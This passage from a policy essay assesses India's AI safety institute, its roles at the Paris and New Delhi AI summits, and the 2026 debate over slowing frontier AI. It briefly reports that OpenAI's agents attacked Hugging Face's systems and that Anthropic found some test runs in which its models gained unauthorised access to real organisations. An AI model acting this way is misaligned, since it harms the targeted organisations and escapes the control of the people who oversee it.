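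India was still not a member in mid-2026, when the network completed its first guidance on good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that evaluators should define what a test is for, choose suitable benchmarks and record how they ran it. They should also control the settings and scoring, because two teams can otherwise get different results from the same model. This is the practical side of the interoperability that Mohanty and Bharadwaj wanted. India can use the guidance, but other governments' institutes agreed on it.

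The members had also agreed that tests should cover different languages and cultures. India could contribute more to this than most of them, and its ministers had asked for such tests at Seoul. Its government may have chosen to stay out or may have had no institute ready to send. Either way, India has lost some influence over technical standards that its companies may later have to meet.

Mohanty and Bharadwaj's warning about losing a place in the talks was only partly right. India didn't need a working institute to take part in the summits. It announced one less than two weeks before the Paris meeting, which it co-chaired, and it hosted the next summit before the institute had a director. Not having a working institute seems to matter more in the technical network, where members contribute test results and staff.

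### Whether India built what Mohanty wanted

*Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, by the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, offers a fairer standard than a direct comparison with Britain. The centre compared existing and planned institutes in eleven jurisdictions, including India, Brazil, Kenya and China, and concluded that developing countries may not be able to copy existing institutes because they have fewer resources and face local risks such as bias and low digital literacy. It recommended that these countries involve many groups in running their institutes, seek more representation in international safety work and allocate money and technical resources carefully.

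India's design follows much of this advice. The partner system can bring in universities, startups and civil society, and several of the projects deal with bias. India has done worse on representation, since it remains outside the network. It has also done worse on resources, since it had spent well over a year without deciding who would lead the institute or what it would do.

The partner system also does not fully provide what Mohanty most wanted, expertise that the government could call on. A university cell can build a good tool for detecting bias, but officials still need someone to interpret the results, compare them with a company's own claims and advise a minister quickly. That work falls to the hub, which had still not been formally constituted in October 2026. Mohanty does not appear to have commented publicly on the delay.

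The institute has not reduced the pressure for regulation either. In the same October speech, Shrivastava said there was a dire need for proper regulation and guardrails. He cited Mythos, a restricted model from Anthropic (Mohanty's employer), and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The next day, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026).

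The consultation paper was still delayed in early December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Mohanty and Bharadwaj had hoped an institute's expertise would help India avoid burdensome rules, but the ministry is now preparing to consult on rules without a fully formed institute to advise it.

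## India as co-chair in Paris and host in New Delhi

India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. Both roles gave India a chance to get what Mohanty had called for in 2024 into international texts, especially common standards and wider access to compute.

Mohanty has said little publicly about either summit, and he doesn't appear to have commented on Paris. His clearest remarks on New Delhi are in the ANI interview of 19 February 2026, in which he recommended India's light-touch framework to other developing countries.

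He also took part in two events connected with the New Delhi summit. In December 2025 he spoke at a closed-door roundtable in California, where Carnegie India and two partner think tanks gathered advice for the Indian hosts. ORF America's *The Need for New Deals* lists the main suggestions without naming who made them, so none can be attributed to him. On the day of the ANI interview, he moderated a panel on how companies make safety decisions about frontier models, with speakers from Google DeepMind, Mastercard and ServiceNow. Lokmat Times' *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety* (2026) quotes several people from the event but not Mohanty. His earlier research is therefore the best guide to what he wanted India to seek.

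### Co-chairing in Paris

Jacob (2025) reported in *India seeks inclusive AI for Global South* that Indian officials sat on all five working groups that prepared the Paris summit. The groups covered international governance, the future of work, safety and security, AI in the public interest, and innovation and culture. President Emmanuel Macron invited Prime Minister Narendra Modi to give the opening address at the leaders' session on 11 February, according to *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (Embassy of India, Paris, 2025). Modi announced in Paris that India would host the next summit.

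It is hard to tell how much India changed the outcome. A month after the summit, Sinha (2025) noted in *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit* that most coverage had ignored India's role as co-host.

According to Aggarwal's *In Paris, Modi pitches for AI for all, Global South*, Modi called for a collective effort to set standards that address risks and build trust, and for access to AI for the Global South. Mohanty had also wanted both. Modi described how India pools compute and offers it cheaply to startups and researchers. But in the text of the address, he offered other countries India's "experience and expertise", not a share of its chips. Near the end he mentioned the fear that machines will become more intelligent than people, and replied that only humans hold the key to their own future.

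The summit as a whole had moved in the same direction. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026) describes a shift away from catastrophic risks and towards an "inclusive approach", with discussions of jobs and the environment and a new initiative for public interest AI. This suited Mohanty and Sahu, who had complained a year earlier about rich countries' "obsession" with existential risk. But France, a rich country, hosted the summit, so pressure from developing countries alone can't explain the change.

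Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The American refusal was more serious for Mohanty's proposed compact, because a plan to spread access to chips and models needs the country whose companies make most of the best ones.

### The New Delhi summit and its declaration

India organised the New Delhi summit around three "sutras", or principles: people, planet and progress. Under them were seven working groups, which it called "chakras". They covered:

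- human capital
- inclusion for social empowerment
- safe and trusted AI
- science
- resilience, innovation and efficiency
- democratising AI resources
- economic growth and social good

Participants in the December roundtable had advised the hosts to choose a few priorities instead of trying to cover everything. India did nearly the opposite, with seven groups and hundreds of sessions. The organisers also set themselves a demanding standard, writing on IndiaAI's official *About Summit* page that the world had to move beyond "aspirational frameworks" to "concrete, measurable impact".

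Sources disagree on how many endorsed the declaration. A headline in Outlook Business gave 70 countries, with more expected. 9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* gives 88 countries and international organisations. Sharma (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, and DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) both give 89. The figures probably differ because endorsements kept arriving, which would make 89 the better figure for the end of February. The total includes organisations, so the number of countries is lower.

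The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but this was a smaller advance on Paris than it appears, because the text was not binding. The United States could endorse it even though the White House official Michael Kratsios said in Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as TIME reported. China was barely present at the summit, which took place in a week that included Chinese New Year.

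Critics saw the summit as a show. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, published the day before the opening, describes last-minute repairs to the main road to the venue and the forced eviction of homeless people who lived along it. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Sharma, who writes for the Takshashila Institution, found it chaotic, with stolen exhibits and a controversy over a Chinese robot dog, but more open to the public than earlier summits.

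The summit's defenders usually cite its size. Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, counts about 300,000 participants, delegations from more than 80 countries and about 20 heads of state, and thinks the summit affirmed India's resolve to lead in AI. Attendance shows that India can bring people together, but it doesn't show much about what they agreed. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the Indian technology publication MediaNama, had a more practical defence. He told Bansal (2026), in *What Is at Stake as Global Leaders Gather for India's AI Summit*, that even with a flat agenda, the amount of government attention would make AI a priority for ministries and states and speed up adoption. He may well be right, but this would benefit India's domestic policy without giving other developing countries any more influence.

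### What the summit agreed on safety

On safety, the summit produced voluntary tools for governments and voluntary pledges from companies. The working group on safe and trusted AI delivered a guidance note on AI governance and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that countries can adapt.

Leading AI companies and some Indian developers joined the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which consist of two pledges. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, the first is to work together to produce evidence on how people use AI, to help governments make policy. The second is to improve how AI works in under-represented languages, partly through better tests.

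Neither deals with the dangers that led to the first summit. TIME noted that the commitments did not overtly mention earlier efforts to coordinate governments on AI risks. Cyrus Hodes co-founded AI Safety Connect, which organised the evening where Mohanty moderated. He welcomed the pledges but said they left open "how safety decisions are actually made at the frontier", how companies assess risks before releasing a model, and who holds them accountable when something goes wrong.

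Balaraman Ravindran, who co-chaired the working group, disputes the charge that India dropped safety. In a podcast interview with Carnegie India, he discussed whether the summit focused less on safety or whether the conversation had changed when it reached the Global South. In *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, who attended all four summits, also rejects the idea that the Delhi agenda diluted safety. Neither is a detached observer, since Ravindran was defending his own group's work and Carnegie India had helped advise the hosts.

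They have a point about language, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developers tested less. Multilingual tests can therefore find serious faults. But this doesn't answer Hodes, because a company could publish good test results in Hindi and Swahili and still decide alone, by its own rules, whether a model is safe enough to release. The company pledges also left out the dangers that India had acknowledged at Seoul.

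The result matches part of what Mohanty had recommended. In his 2025 report on self-regulation, he wanted an Indian safety institute to develop benchmarks and promote "the widespread adoption of AI safety tools". The Trusted AI Commons could do some of this for many countries at once. His larger aim with Bharadwaj in 2024 was for governments to rely on each other's tests. A library of tools achieves that only if institutes also agree on how to run them.

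Developing countries also used the summit to organise among themselves. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Urvashi Aneja, one of the critics of India's guidelines, launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI there because organisations from these countries remain under-represented in safety work. Ministers from Singapore and Malaysia were on the programme for a session on how such countries could act together. The National e-Governance Division's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes the alternative to acting together as remaining "rule-takers". At the evening event, the IT minister of the Indian state of Telangana went further, saying that the Global South was already writing safety standards, though India's national safety institute had no director at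 the time.

### What it agreed on access

The summit achieved least on access, the area where Mohanty had asked for most. The main result is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary, non-binding framework for sharing the basic resources needed to build AI. The charter is closer to wording than to a tool, since it obliges nobody to supply chips or money. Saurabh Garg, the top civil servant in India's statistics ministry, chaired the relevant working group and discussed its work in *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg 2026).

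India got much the same result from GPAI in 2023. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* reports a similar judgement on the whole summit by Marília Maciel, who argues that India broadened the debate but that many of its priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives. She also worries that new charters and platforms duplicate older ones. Mohanty had been realistic about this in his ANI interview, saying that governments would struggle to agree on fair access.

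Participants in the December roundtable had raised a more specific problem, which they called "model assurance". A country that builds its services on a foreign company's model needs some guarantee that the model will stay available if politics change. They suggested keeping copies of models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in the country and running more AI on local devices.

The American export-control directive led Anthropic to shut down two models in June 2026. According to Lakshmi T, one startup, Lindy, then moved all of its Claude traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. A voluntary charter offers no protection against such an order. Open models did give developers a fallback, which supports the roundtable's advice about local copies, but relying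 on Chinese ones is awkward for India because the two countries are rivals.

During the summit, India's government joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for semiconductor supply chains and advanced manufacturing, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The alliance may help India get chips, but it does nothing for poorer countries outside it. A government can reasonably secure its own supply and also speak for those countries, but the agreement with Washington is likely to matter more to India's access than anything in the declaration. The DGA Group, a consultancy, thought the summit had strengthened India's ambition to be a trusted partner of the United States, which is in some tension with speaking for the Global South as a whole.

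### Dependence on private companies

The harshest criticism concerns who owns the technology. The 9DASHLINE article argues that India's digital "public" infrastructure relies too heavily on private firms, which contradicts the country's talk of digital sovereignty. It also describes an AI supply chain that depends on underpaid labour and natural resources from the Global South, and warns that India is losing the chance to offer an alternative to American and Chinese leadership.

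This bears on Mohanty's argument because he and Sahu had presented digital public infrastructure as India's main credential. The Indian state helped create that infrastructure, but the most capable AI models and chips belong to a few foreign companies. An advice service for farmers could run on Indian identity and payment systems and still stop working if an American company withdrew its model.

Aneja told Bansal that Indian states were courting large technology companies for investment after the cut to the IndiaAI Mission's budget. In her view, these companies are "selling sovereignty as a service". At the summit, by contrast, an American official argued that no country could realistically be self-sufficient in AI, and that governments should build their own capabilities on top of American technology.

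In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) describe every summit in the series as a tussle between the host government's ambitions and the AI industry. They think the original vision of a safety summit was diluted, and they question India's claim to lead the Global South. One of them, Astha Kapoor, gave Bansal a more sympathetic explanation of the government's thinking. She said officials believe that adoption is the path to development and don't see it as an immediate problem if this entrenches large technology companies.

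The official's point about self-sufficiency is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle how much dependence is acceptable or on what terms. Pahwa, who defended the summit's effect on adoption, thought Indian models had already lost the competition for Indian users to ChatGPT and Gemini. Investment pledges at the summit, which Outlook Business put at $250 billion for infrastructure, will bring more data centres to India but won't by themselves give the government or Indian startups a say over prices and access. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), introducing its essays on the summit, also warns that the data centres will strain water, energy and the electricity grid, and wants sustainability conditions set before companies build them.

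### What it agreed on development

The government cared most about development. In a speech that the Atlantic Council quotes, S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, had called AI "probably the last opportunity" for countries of the Global South to grow rich before they grow old. The declaration is mostly about spreading AI's benefits widely, but it sets out aspirations on this subject without creating obligations.

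The practical results are again voluntary. With France, UNESCO and other partners, India launched the Resilient AI Challenge to encourage systems that need fewer resources, according to the National e-Governance Division (2026). Such systems suit countries with little compute better than a race to build the largest model. The companies' pledge on languages is also practical, since a health or farming service is of little use to people who can't understand it.

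Singh and colleagues defend the focus on development, but there is more doubt about the tools in the Carnegie collection. According to one of its essays, it is unclear whether "the Commons" will help countries learn from each other's use of AI or join other "well-intentioned but underutilized multilateral initiatives". The doubt is somewhat more credible because the analysts who raise it are otherwise sympathetic to the summit. A database of successful projects is cheap to set up, but a health ministry that wants to copy a project still needs data, staff and money, and someone has to keep the database current after the summit's organisers have moved on.

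Development is also where the summit came closest to Mohanty's hopes. He and Sahu had predicted that India's record would persuade other countries to listen. Brookings found India's pragmatic approach and its use of AI in digital public infrastructure "very much on display", and described a side event at which Indian AI leaders met representatives from Africa and Asia to explore uses of AI. Some countries were therefore willing to listen, but they may not copy India's light-touch rules along with its applications, since a government can adopt an Indian farming tool and regulate it strictly.

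Dhruv Garg, of the Indian Governance and Policy Project, suggested a stricter test to Bansal, that the summit should lead to permanent representation for developing countries in standard-setting, research and funding.

### India's position since the summit

The United Nations offers some of that representation. It has appointed Ravindran to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members serve in a personal capacity and not for their governments. The UN also scheduled a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva for July 2026, open to all its member states. India could claim to speak for non-member developing countries at GPAI, but those countries can represent themselves at the UN.

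By September the international debate had turned to whether companies should slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. That month, India hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia and Brazil. Mithun MK (2026) complained in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* that the leaders' declaration called for access, safety, security and cooperation on AI but not for restraint on frontier development.

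Mithun MK wants India to back a temporary and verifiable pause. Frontier companies would give independent evaluators access to their training systems and incident reports, and governments would agree on capability levels that trigger more tests or a halt. He bases his case on incidents that have already happened, such as the attack on Hugging Face, rather than on predictions of extinction. After that attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. He also insists that a pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to protect their lead.

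Others think India has more urgent work. Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) presents India's task as building compute, models and safeguards while closing gaps in its AI industry. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) think wider adoption and managing its consequences are more immediate concerns for a country that isn't yet at the frontier. Vincent Belinga, a senior World Bank economist, advised India to spread existing applications through the economy and invest only selectively in frontier capabilities, according to Webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026).

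These positions conflict less than they seem to. A pause on more powerful models would leave India free to use existing ones, as Belinga recommends. India would have more reason to object if the limits also covered its own, less capable models, or if the pause came with new export restrictions. It could support a pause on the condition that neither happened.

Mohanty doesn't appear to have taken a public position on a slowdown, and his employer's view is not evidence of his own. But he would recognise one obstacle from his earlier work, which is that the Indian government would need its own experts to judge the evaluators' findings.
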